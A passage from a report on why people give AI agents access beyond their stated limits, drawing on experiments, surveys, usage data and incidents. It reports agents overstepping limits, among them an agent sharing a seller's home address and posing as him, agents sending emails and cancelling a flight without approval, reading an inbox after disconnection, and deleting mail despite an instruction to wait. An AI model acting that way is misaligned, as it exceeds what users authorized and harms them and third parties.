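Seeing an agent fail can restore users' attention, but possibly not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 programmers each complete six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed an automatic check, and sometimes had a defect that the check missed. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They fixed 12 of 24 when the defect came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly between the failure and the defect.

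Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The study also measured how well people check finished code, which isn't the same as granting access. If permissions work similarly, though, a user who becomes cautious after an agent's mistake might relax again once the agent gets something right. Participants were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 tasks.

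### Free pizza and the order of options

An older experiment shows how little it can take to change what people disclose. In 2014, a student club offered every undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in Bitcoin. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) studied the 3,108 who signed up. The students rated how much they cared about privacy and then made several choices that affected it.

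Students first had to list their friends' email addresses, and could protect those friends by entering only invalid ones. Half of the students then received a second request, which offered a free pizza to share with the friends they named. Of that half, about 5% gave only invalid addresses when there was no reward, and 2.5% did so when offered the pizza. Students who said they valued privacy highly responded much like the others.

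Offering pizza roughly halved the number of students who protected their friends, but this was only two or three students in a hundred, because nearly all of them had given at least one real address without a reward. The two requests also differed in more than the reward. The ordinary one asked for five friends, while the pizza one asked for three friends "you would like to share a pizza with." A student might reasonably name a friend for a free meal but not for a Bitcoin directory. The information also belonged partly to the friends, who had no say in whether it was shared, as happens when an agent reads a user's inbox.

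The students then chose among four digital wallets, which appeared in random order. When a wallet that worked like a bank account came first, 78% of students picked one of that type, compared with 65% when it came lower down. The share choosing an open-source wallet that was harder for the government to track rose from 8% to 12% when that wallet came first. This shows that page layout can affect choices much as defaults do, although the first option wasn't preselected. The effect persisted when students saw a table comparing the wallets' privacy.

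Some students also read a reassuring text about encryption, which protected the initial delivery of their Bitcoin but not their later transactions. These students were then 3.8 percentage points less likely to keep their wallets separate from their bank accounts. Athey and colleagues call the results for this text only suggestive. Still, an agent company that advertises one real safeguard might also make users careless about risks that the safeguard doesn't cover.

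The journal version, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), concludes that more information about privacy didn't stop students from going against their stated preferences. Hossain and colleagues found that information helped a great deal. The results may differ because Hossain's volunteers only had to judge requests, whereas the students were trying to get their $100. People who use an agent to finish an errand are probably more like the students.

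Athey and colleagues offered two readings of their results. People may need protection from choices they make too easily, or they may care less about privacy than they claim when they can say so without giving anything up. If the second reading is right, a stated limit can be lower than a person's actual risk tolerance, and exceeding it may not go against what the person wants.

### The missing experiment on rivalry

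None of these experiments varied whether participants had rivals, and no known experiment does so while also recording each person's limit beforehand. Participants approved things they had ruled out, shared data they knew was unnecessary and let dangerous commands through without having anyone to compete against, so ignorance, fatigue and screen design were enough to produce broad grants. Competition might add to these causes, but we can't tell from these experiments whether it does.

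The closest evidence is the experiment on TikTok and Instagram, in which students asked for less money to quit when they heard that others would get the same offer. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry: "we will be behind, because others are using AI tools." But that person was talking about using AI at all, not about giving it more access.

Experiments on time pressure could also help, because people who are competing often have to hurry. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes giving some participants more questions than they can answer in the time available and observing what they delegate to an AI. The experiment is only a plan so far, and its results would show the effect of time pressure without separating it from the effect of having rivals.

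Researchers could adapt Yan's design to test the effect of rivalry directly. Participants would state their limits and then use an agent to look for an apartment. Half would be told that other applicants had agents that reply within seconds. The agent, its risks and the number of prompts would be the same for everyone. If each participant made one decision about whether to cross a limit, and 43% crossed it without rivals and 58% with them, the researchers would need about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An online study could easily recruit that many.

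### Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

Experiments have had more success measuring what users gain when their agent is better than other people's. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Each had a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting them.

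Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. These estimates may be somewhat too high, because agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better opportunities. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no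 statistically significant difference.

The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and later saw both sets of results without knowing which model had acted for them. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people and only a few dollars at stake per deal, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction.

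Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation in 2025. But a stronger model isn't the same as wider access. Opus and Haiku worked from the same interviews and had the same authority to make deals, so a participant could have gained the advantage by paying for a better model, without connecting another account. Wider access might also help, since an agent that could read old receipts would know what the bike had cost. But it might hurt if another agent tricked the user's agent into revealing the most its owner would pay. To measure the value of access, researchers would have to give the same model access to different amounts of data.

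The trap in the worked example requires a competitive stake of more than $30 a month. If wider access were worth as much as a stronger model, about $2.50 per deal, reaching that stake would take more than 12 deals a month, and few people trade that often. If the advantage instead stays at an eighth of the price, a single purchase of more than $240 each month would be enough. Project Deal involved mostly cheap items, so its results can't show whether the advantage is closer to a fixed amount per deal or a fixed share of the price.

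The participants' failure to notice also means that losing to other users is less likely to make people fear losing. Someone who doesn't realize they got a worse price has no reason to give their agent more access. Losing an apartment is easier to notice, but the applicant may never learn that someone else's agent answered first. Many users may hear about such disadvantages mainly from companies that sell agents, as when Robinhood promises its customers hard-to-get restaurant tables.

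## What people say they would allow, and what they grant

In Yan's experiment, about half the people who wrote their own rules approved something they had earlier said an assistant should never do. Checking for the same pattern among real users requires knowing both the limit each person stated and the access they later granted. Surveys can provide the stated limits and company records can provide the access granted, but both are rarely available for the same people.

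### What British and American adults would allow

In April 2026, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with bank accounts for the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* asked whether they would give an AI "real time access to your banking and financial data." 13% said yes, 70% said no, and the rest didn't know. Among people who already used AI, 18% said yes.

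Yonder also described three versions of an AI service to each person. The first only made recommendations, the second could act but asked permission each time, and the third acted alone within rules the customer had set. The table shows the share who said they would definitely or probably use each version.

| Service | Recommends | Acts with permission | Acts alone within rules |
|---|---|---|---|
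| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| All services | 36% | 30% | 20% |

The same people judged all three versions, so the decline reflects what each of them would accept. But everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some people may have grown warier because they thought they should.

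The first row doesn't fit well with the 13%. In its mildest version, the money-moving service "can check your bank accounts and keep an eye on your money," which requires close to real-time access. Yet 24% would use it, and 16% would use the version that moves money by itself. Part of the difference may come from counting "probably" as a yes. The wording probably matters too, because one question names the access and the other describes what the customer gets for it. Someone could refuse the access when asked about it directly and still accept the service, without any pressure from rivals. The question about the service measures risk tolerance better, because risk tolerance depends on the particular agent and its benefits.

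Many Americans are also wary of letting agents handle their money without their approval. For its *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), Consumer Reports asked a random sample of 4,073 US adults in September and October 2025 how comfortable they would be with an agent doing various things "without needing your approval each time." For transfers between their own accounts to avoid fees, 32% were comfortable. But 64% were uncomfortable with an agent buying routine products when supplies ran low, and 74% with one applying for a loan or credit card. Being able to approve each action would make 45% of respondents more comfortable, while 25% said nothing would.

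Many people also misjudge who would pay for a mistake. Only 6% of the Americans thought the consumer should bear the most responsibility for harm from a financial decision the agent made without their specific approval, although Stripe's and Robinhood's terms put much of that loss on the customer. The FCA asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. About 40% knew they would have no formal way to complain, and 21% chose a protection that doesn't exist.

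People who used AI for their finances were about as likely to answer correctly (39%), but 41% of them believed in a nonexistent protection. The extra mistakes came from people who would otherwise have said they didn't know. This fits the ignorance explanation, though the survey can't show whether the false belief led people to use AI or came from using it.

### Why the figures vary so much

Surveys by companies with an interest in AI shopping tend to find more enthusiasm. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported on a survey by the marketing firm Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something without approving that transaction. In the Consumer Reports survey, only about a quarter were comfortable with an agent making routine purchases without approval. Someone who would let an AI reorder toothpaste a single time counts toward Croud's 69%, but may not want an agent that keeps buying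 whatever seems to be running low.

YouGov found that 42% of 1,000 Americans were very or somewhat likely to let AI make purchases for them. Chain Store Age reported that 53% of consumers in surveys by the logistics company Radial would require approval before any purchase. In a YouGov poll of 2,080 British adults for the payments company ACI Worldwide, 19% trusted AI agents to follow their guidance on everyday purchases, while 55% trusted a human expert, according to Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce*.

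Because answers are this sensitive to wording, a researcher could find many people exceeding their limits, or hardly any, depending on which question was used to set the limit. It is safest to ask about the exact access that the person will later be asked to grant.

### More people are willing than have done it

In the surveys, more people say they would grant access than have granted it. We might expect the reverse if competition had already pushed large numbers of people past their limits. In Radial's survey, 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it. Only 1% of Consumer Reports' respondents said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection.

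The FCA found that 16% of British consumers used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of these, 14% had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software, or about 2% of everyone surveyed. Both the British and American surveys took place before Muse and Dots launched, when few people had an agent to connect.

Totals like these can hide people who grant access they say they would not allow. If 70% of a group rule out some kind of access and 40% grant it, at least 10% must have done both. If the two shares add up to less than 100%, it may be that nobody did. In the FCA survey, 70% ruled out real-time bank access and about 2% had granted ongoing access of some kind, a total of only 72%. The hundred or so people who had granted it could all have come from the 13% who were willing, or all from the 70% who were not.

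The FCA could check whether people grant more access than they say they would allow, because it asked the same people about both. It would still need to know whether the limit or the grant came first, and whether the access included a bank account. If a survey and a company's records cover different people, they can't show that any individual both set a limit and granted access beyond it, even when the shares for each add up to more than 100%.

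Neither survey asked whether people would grant more access to keep up with others. The FCA's closest question was what would make people more likely to use AI for their money. Only 11% put friends or family using and recommending it among their top three reasons, while 32% chose clear rules protecting them if something went wrong. A friend's recommendation is also mostly information about whether the product works, rather than pressure to keep up. A survey could test for competitive pressure as the proposed apartment experiment would, by telling only half its respondents that rival applicants have agents.

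### Software practitioners and their deadlines

*Let the Agent Do It?* asked the same people about their limits and their habits. The researchers interviewed 18 practitioners, half of them in Sweden, between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115. They recruited participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may have been more likely to take part. The questions about permissions went only to the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

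In the study, 59% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email and other personal information, and 56% said they would never give it administrator control of their machine. But only 48% said they read access requests carefully, while 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Someone who approves by default is unlikely to notice a request for something they have ruled out. However, the study gives only totals, so the people with the firmest limits may also have been the ones who read carefully.

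Repetition was one reason interview participants stopped reviewing requests. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests all looked alike, and another complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Some people had better reasons for paying less attention: several worked in a sandbox, where the agent could do little damage, and 32% of survey respondents watched an agent less closely after it had proved reliable.

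At least two of the 18 interviewees reviewed the agent's work less carefully when they faced deadlines. The one who described almost abandoning review had three hours to deliver something, and tested the code without reading it. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. In the survey, 42% said they sometimes cut short or skipped their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information, but a single answer covered all those causes, so we can't tell how often time was the reason.

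A deadline at work also differs from the pressure on a consumer because a manager can set it, and an employee who refuses to hurry may harm their standing or career. If the agent then deletes the wrong files, much of the loss falls on the employer, so a programmer who approves commands hastily may be exceeding the company's risk tolerance rather than their own. The apartment hunter has no manager and can stop searching for the evening, but risks their own money and inbox.

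Employers can also provide sandboxes and restrict what agents may do, which few people could arrange at home. 31% of the practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. People may therefore be less cautious with their own accounts than their conduct at work suggests, even though deadlines are tighter at work.

### Automatic approval grows with experience

Usage records don't depend on people remembering their habits accurately. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

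Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people gradually come to trust the agent and shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

This kind of trust could be justified, because a user who gives a more reliable agent more freedom may be taking no more risk than before. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

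However, the figures don't show that individual users changed. Suppose that 20% of new users always approve automatically and the others never do. If the first group is three times as likely to reach session 750, it will make up 43% of users at that point, although nobody has changed a setting. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, so some selection of this kind is likely. Following the same accounts from their first session would separate this selection from changes in individual behavior.

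The interruptions are also weaker evidence of careful supervision than they seem. Users most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Those users were paying attention to the work, but not necessarily watching for dangerous actions. An interruption may also come too late to stop a command that deletes a folder within a second.

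Some users may have granted more access than they realized. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without a permission prompt. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules like one that let the agent run any Python program. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing every command, because a Python program can do almost anything. A user who thinks of Python as one tool among many could easily miss this.

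*Let the Agent Do It?* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93% for the approval rate on the remaining prompts, and by August 2026 the rate was 97%. Users may have become less careful, but the rate would also rise if the agent proposed fewer bad commands.

Automatic approval doesn't always mean more risk. In sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, agents sometimes took harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that were at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. This happened in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with Anthropic's automatic checker. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. If the settings did cause the difference, some people reduced their risk by switching from manual approval to the automatic checker.

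How much trust experience can justify depends on how often the danger occurs. If an agent made a serious mistake in 1% of tasks, a user would have only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tasks without one, so someone who has done so has good reason to think such mistakes are rarer than that. But if an attack succeeded once in 10,000 tasks, 97% of users would get through 300 tasks without one. They would learn almost nothing about that risk from their good experience, even if a single attack could empty their account.

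### What developers install

Data on tools are broader than one company's records, but less direct. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 tools that developers published for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Some tools only read or analyze data, while others act, such as by sending an email or editing a file. Tools that act rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer.

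These tools made up only 36% of those published, so people downloaded them more than their number would suggest. But a download doesn't show whether anyone used the tool or let it act without approval. About 90% of downloads were for software and other IT work. The count also leaves out the ready-made connections in chatbots, which most consumers would use to link an email account.

Developers' choices may still be an early sign of what consumers will do. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and Stein notes that Anthropic added its own to its chatbot in April 2025 and OpenAI did the same in August. The trend suggests demand is moving from agents that read toward agents that act. It can't show whether the people installing these tools felt any pressure or had ever set a limit.

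### Instinct's retention claim

Instinct's founder, Noah Shinn, is one of the few people to have described when consumers connect sensitive accounts to an agent. According to Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a Chinese version of an interview with him, ordinary users usually take two to three weeks to open up a bank card, their email or their full calendar. They may be waiting until they trust the agent, or their resistance may wear down. Shinn claims that about 80% of users who have linked at least one sensitive account and seen the agent's value stay for the long term. Huxiu also reports that purchases through Instinct were running at more than $1 billion a year, about half of it for travel.

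The 80% figure is a claim by the founder of a company that was raising money, and it probably describes a small group. Huxiu reports that Instinct's user base had recently been growing by 10% to 11% a day. At 10% a day, the number of users grows 7.4-fold in three weeks, so if Instinct had kept that up and lost nobody, about 86% of its users would have joined within that time. Most users would barely have reached the point at which people link a card, and it was too early to know whether they would stay. Those who had joined earlier were the first users of an invitation-only product and were probably keener than most.

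Even if the figure is accurate, linking an account may not make people stay. People who already like the agent are more likely to give it a card, and others may stay because moving their accounts and instructions to another agent would be a nuisance. Retention could therefore be high whether users are satisfied or regret how much they have shared.

### The privacy paradox

Many people worry about AI and use it anyway. Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Americans think AI will put their personal information at risk. In its February 2026 survey, 36% also said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, up from 22% two years earlier. Researchers call this kind of mismatch between stated worries and behavior the privacy paradox.

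One response, common in economics, is to trust what people do over what they say. Athey and colleagues, for example, suggested that the MIT students might care less about privacy than they claimed. On this view, a user who says "never my inbox" and then links it to an agent to save an hour has revealed their true preference.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove replies that there is no paradox, because general attitudes about privacy and particular choices concern different things. A person who links an inbox to a particular agent for a particular errand has judged only the risk of doing that. We can't infer from that how much they value privacy in general, or what they would do with another company or a clearer explanation. People also face far too many such decisions to investigate each one properly.

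His argument weakens the case for treating every broad grant as proof that people don't care, but it also makes it harder to show that users exceed their own risk tolerance. If a particular choice can't disprove a general attitude, then showing that the choice was a mistake requires a specific limit, such as "I would not let this agent send email without asking me," rather than a general statement such as "I worry about my data."

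*From Fragmentation to Integration* (Xu and Li, 2026) reviews research on people who feel that controlling their data is hopeless, and who protect information less when they think others already have it. Such a person might connect an inbox out of resignation, without trusting the agent or feeling pressure to keep up.

Concern about privacy can even be a reason to grant broad access. Xu and Li showed 116 Americans storyboards of nine imaginary privacy agents. The three most popular would work partly or entirely on their own to clean up or manage information that people had already shared. To remove old posts from a dozen services, an agent needs access to all of them. The participants didn't have to hand over any passwords, but their answers show how someone very worried about privacy could still want an agent with wide access.

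People's behavior is least informative about their preferences when they are competing. Students who would have paid to have everyone quit TikTok kept using it, so their use showed only what they preferred while others stayed on the app. Similarly, an apartment hunter who gives an agent a payment card shows only that they prefer to do so when other applicants' agents can already pay.

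## Incidents, and how users responded

Publicly reported incidents show, at least in outline, how one person responds to an accident, which surveys and usage records rarely do. Someone gives an agent access, the agent does something they didn't expect, and they either reduce its access or leave it unchanged. If competition pushes people past their own risk tolerance, some users should keep an agent connected even after an incident that upset them, and should cite fear of falling behind others as a reason.

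### A stranger at Matt Robb's building

Matt Robb, the Facebook Marketplace seller, is a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology. In September 2026, he noticed the agent's avatar on Instagram and let it handle the sale of a computer keyboard. He says in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) that he went into it "like a guinea pig." He gave the agent standing permission for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), and had also entered his home address as the pickup location.

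Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) describes the incident, based on the Guardian's reporting. On a Saturday, a buyer named Usman asked whether Robb's keyboard was still available. Muse replied at once, agreed on a price and sent him Robb's home address. Several hours later, Usman arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was outside. Muse answered, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman gave up after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse apologized in Robb's name for getting "tied up." Robb didn't message Usman himself until a day after that, and until then Usman had thought he was dealing with a person.

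Nobody lost money, but Usman's family wasted an evening and a stranger learned where Robb lived. Robb and Usman made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. According to 凤凰网's *Meta AI智能体Muse被指未经许可泄露用户住址，擅自约买家上门交易* (2026), a Chinese account of the Guardian story, Meta's David Singleton also wrote that the company had looked into similar complaints and repeatedly found that Muse was following users' direct instructions.

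Robb says he never allowed Muse to share his address with buyers. His account and Singleton's defense of Muse can both be true, because permission to answer messages includes permission to send an address unless the settings treat addresses separately. Robb largely disconnected the agent afterwards, which fits the explanation that he hadn't understood what he was permitting. He said he tried Muse out of curiosity, and he showed no sign of regret at giving up the advantage that replying within seconds gives a seller over slower ones.

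### Instinct testers and their inboxes

Several people who tested Instinct in August had trouble with the email they had connected to it. *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table* collects their posts on X. Its publisher, Captain Compliance, sells privacy software and so has an interest in alarming readers, but the article mostly quotes or paraphrases the testers.

| Tester | What happened | What the tester did |
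|---|---|---|
| Katie Jacobs Stanton, investor | Instinct sent an "innocuous" email for her without checking first | Disconnected her email |
| Claire Vo | Instinct went on summarizing her inbox after she had disconnected it | Asked the agent why, and reported its answer |
| Peter Yang, product designer | Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked | Reported the problem, and later the fix |
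| Alex Cohen, startup founder | He saw how easily an email could steer the agent | Deleted his account |

Vo's agent replied that it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. An agent can be wrong about its own storage, but Yang's experience supports its answer. Instinct later added a control for deleting outside data and told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. Disconnecting an account and deleting the copies are still separate steps, so a user who believes they have withdrawn access may have left the copies in place.

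Another tester, Anita Kirkovska, became worried when Instinct took a sign-up code from her email to finish a restaurant booking. She wanted the booking, but saw that an agent with access to an inbox can use it to get into other accounts.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* classes these reports as a hazard rather than an incident. The explanation, which an AI wrote, is that nobody had documented any actual harm. The classification seems right for Stanton's email but less convincing for Vo, who found the agent still using her mail after she had withdrawn her permission.

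It took little for Stanton and Cohen to leave Instinct. Stanton had suffered no damage she could name, and Cohen left over a danger that had not yet hurt him. Both work among investors and founders who were praising Instinct at the time, so if their peers' enthusiasm created pressure to stay connected, it wasn't enough to keep either of them.

### Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, after she had told it to wait for her approval. She wrote on X that the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she tried it on her real one. The real inbox held so much more mail that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and the compressed version omitted her instruction to wait. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

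Some accounts say the agent wiped out Yue's inbox, while others say it deleted or archived some hundreds of messages. The difference matters because archived mail isn't lost, and email services commonly keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a few weeks. Because Yue ran OpenClaw herself, she had no vendor to ask for a refund or a repair. She called it a rookie mistake. How much access she gave the agent afterwards is less clear than in Robb's case.

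Yue had set a limit that should have kept the agent to drafting for her approval. But the limit was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could already act in the mailbox, so she had given it more access than she thought. A read-only connection would have prevented the agent from changing the mailbox even if it forgot her instruction.

### Losses in money

Public reports of financial loss are scarcer, and the amounts are modest. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) describes two, both from users' posts on X about Instinct. A man in Los Angeles had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant reservation that he said he hadn't authorized. Another user asked the agent to look up the terms for canceling a flight, and it canceled the flight before showing the cost. Both reports rely on the users' own accounts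 of what they asked for, and an agent acting on a vague request could look much like one acting without authorization.

Mistakes of $200 would add up to $50 a month, the figure in the worked example of the trap, only if each user suffered one every four months. None of these cases involves the much larger loss the example assumed. That may be because such losses are very rare, or because personal agents had been in wide use for only a few months.

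An agent can also get its user locked out of an account. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) describes how, in early October, more than 20 new listings appeared in quick succession on software engineer Alex Wennerberg's eBay profile while he was trying out Instinct. eBay took this for a break-in, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. Wennerberg called the situation "complete Wild West." Automation can save a seller an afternoon of typing, but the site may mistake it for theft, and a seller who depends on the account for income could lose much more than $200 while it stays locked.

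### An agent that checked for tables all day

In the clearest case of user competition, the investor JC Bahr-de Stefano had his Instinct agent look for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib in Manhattan in August 2026, and the booking service Resy cut off his account. Jackson (2026) says in *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?* that Resy banned him, while Direct Message News calls it a temporary suspension.

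Bahr-de Stefano then asked the agent what it had been doing and posted its answer. The agent said it had searched for a free table on each date in a three-week window every ten minutes, day and night, with each search taking 17 to 19 requests. At nine each morning, when the restaurant released new tables, it had checked every 0.4 seconds for two and a half minutes. It estimated the total at roughly 200 requests an hour, but the activity it described averages about 110 to 130, so the estimate may be imprecise. If 10,000 diners each ran an agent making 200 requests an hour, the service would have to answer 2 million requests an hour, mostly for tables that aren't available.

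This behavior follows from the rule that the first person to ask gets the table, which means that even a slight speed advantage can decide who gets it. An agent that checks every 0.4 seconds finds a new table after 0.2 seconds on average. A person who reloads the page every five seconds takes 2.5 seconds on average, and then still has to click.

Barmann (2026), in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, tried to book at Julius' Castle in San Francisco the moment reservations opened and saw a whole month disappear in about 90 seconds. Barmann suspects bots, though a crowd of people logging on at noon could have the same effect. That explanation is less plausible for a one-night pizza event in the city, where a customer complained that everything was gone within two seconds, while a table for two was in checkout.

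Speed also affects how much access an agent needs. If a table is gone in two seconds, an agent that waits for its owner's approval will lose it even if the owner answers within ten. To win, the agent needs the owner's login, perhaps a stored card, and permission to book without asking. Users who keep the safer setting are therefore at a disadvantage against those who allow automatic approval. Jackson asks New Yorkers whether they would give an agent their credit card details for the spicy rigatoni at Carbone.

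As in the trap model, the advantage disappears once everyone has it. If 50 diners with equally fast agents compete for 10 tables, each has a 20% chance, the same as if all 50 booked equally slowly by phone. The agents also create new problems for restaurants. Amanda Signorelli, a co-owner of Golden Steer in New York, told Grub Street that AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled and to contain errors, such as a table for five when the party is two. When an agent books a table and later cancels, another diner may already have missed the chance to eat there that evening.

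But the case doesn't show that Bahr-de Stefano went beyond his own risk tolerance. The volume of requests surprised him, and he called Resy's action "totally fair." He seems to have wanted a table and used a tool that could look for one, without thinking much about how it would search. He never mentioned other people's agents as a reason for using his. The case does show that giving an agent more access is an advantage in the competition for tables. Whether that advantage leads reluctant diners to connect a card is still an open question.

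### How a lottery or an auction would change the race

In a lottery, diners could enter at any time before a deadline and the restaurant would draw the winners at random, so entering faster would give no advantage. A person who spent a minute filling in the form would have the same chance as someone using an agent. An agent that asked for approval would lose nothing by waiting, so r in the trap would fall close to zero.

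This works only if each person gets one entry. With 100 people and 10 tables, everyone has a 10% chance. If one person uses an agent to enter under nine extra names, their chance of getting at least one table rises to about 63%, and people start competing again, this time by creating fake accounts. Restaurants already have some defenses against fake accounts. A restaurateur interviewed on Resy's site describes charging $2.50 a head to book, checking identification at the door and limiting how many reservations a guest can hold.

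An auction with a deadline would also remove the reward for speed, and it would bring the restaurant more money. But diners would then compete on price, and some might feel pressure to raise their agent's spending limit. Diners who can't pay would lose the chance that a lottery gives them.

Bahr-de Stefano himself suggested that a booking site could use its own system to look for tables. A diner would tell Resy which restaurants and dates they wanted. No outside agent would need a password or a card, so access would stay with a company that already has it. This might serve diners better than the race for reservations, but it would also protect the site's business from Instinct and Muse.

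So far, restaurants and booking platforms have mostly responded by trying to shut agents out. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Resy has banned bots and that some British owners are going back to telephone bookings. Going back to the telephone may not help much, since agents can make calls too. Dave Strauss of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine answered a call from one in November, asked whether it was a bot, and told it never to call again. A ban relieves honest diners of the pressure to use bots only if it catches most of the people who break it. If it catches only careless users, the diners who obey it will be at an even greater disadvantage.

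### People who refused

Some people refuse to give agents access at all. In *I'll Wait* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber writes that he would never let a stranger use his Mac, even for a minute while he watched, and that he sees no reason to treat an agent differently. He also refused to give Muse access to his email, calendar and bank, and acknowledged that this made it "basically just a toy" for him. When he wrote this, Muse had been the most popular iPhone app for a week.

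In his essay, Gruber himself rules out some other explanations. He understands what the access would do and sees the appeal, having long considered hiring a human assistant. He wasn't short of information or worn down by prompts, and popularity didn't sway him. He objected because he lacked trust, which he would also want to build with a human assistant before granting access. He bets that he will eventually give an agent some access, "to some carefully measured extent." If he does, that alone won't show that he has gone past his limit, because he has already said that the limit depends on trust.

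The security expert Hed Kovetz, who was tempted but also refused, told CBS News that leading companies had rushed agents to market without sufficient security. He responded by granting agents less access. His account supports the idea that competition among vendors makes a given grant of access riskier, though he was judging the companies' decisions from outside.

Other people's incidents can have the same effect as a user's own. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* cites that incident as the reason its author isn't ready to rely on agents. Some early adopters also told Business Insider that they had restricted or deleted their agents.

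### People who were uneasy and carried on

Bhatia, the reviewer who used Instinct for a month, is closer to the kind of user the claim about competition describes. He values his privacy and called connecting his Gmail "a pretty big deal." Instinct then sent a reply to a company's press representative before he had approved the final text. Nothing bad came of it, and he kept using the agent after telling it always to ask first.

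He was planning a wedding and had fallen behind on important emails, which the agent got answered. It also chased missing airline points and built an interactive wedding invitation that no vendor he contacted could make within his budget. His reasons had nothing to do with rivals. He knew and stated the risk, and accepted it for a large benefit, which fits informed acceptance better than the other explanations.

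However, Bhatia's remedy was weak, because Yue had also relied on an instruction to ask first when her agent deleted her mail. Bhatia may well have believed that he had restricted his agent to drafting emails for his approval, but it could still send them without it. A user can therefore respond sensibly to an incident and remain nearly as exposed as before.

Reviewers also have a reason to carry on that most people lack. Robb and Bhatia both test technology for a living, and a reviewer who refuses to connect an inbox has less to write about than a competitor who connects one, although Gruber did write a column about refusing. This is a form of user competition, because granting access helps a reviewer keep an audience, but neither Robb nor Bhatia described it that way.

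Some testers had no misgivings. One wrote that Instinct "feels like magic," in a post collected by Captain Compliance. Stanton, however, thought people, including herself, were trading away privacy and control for such tools, often without fully understanding the trade.

### What the public cases leave out

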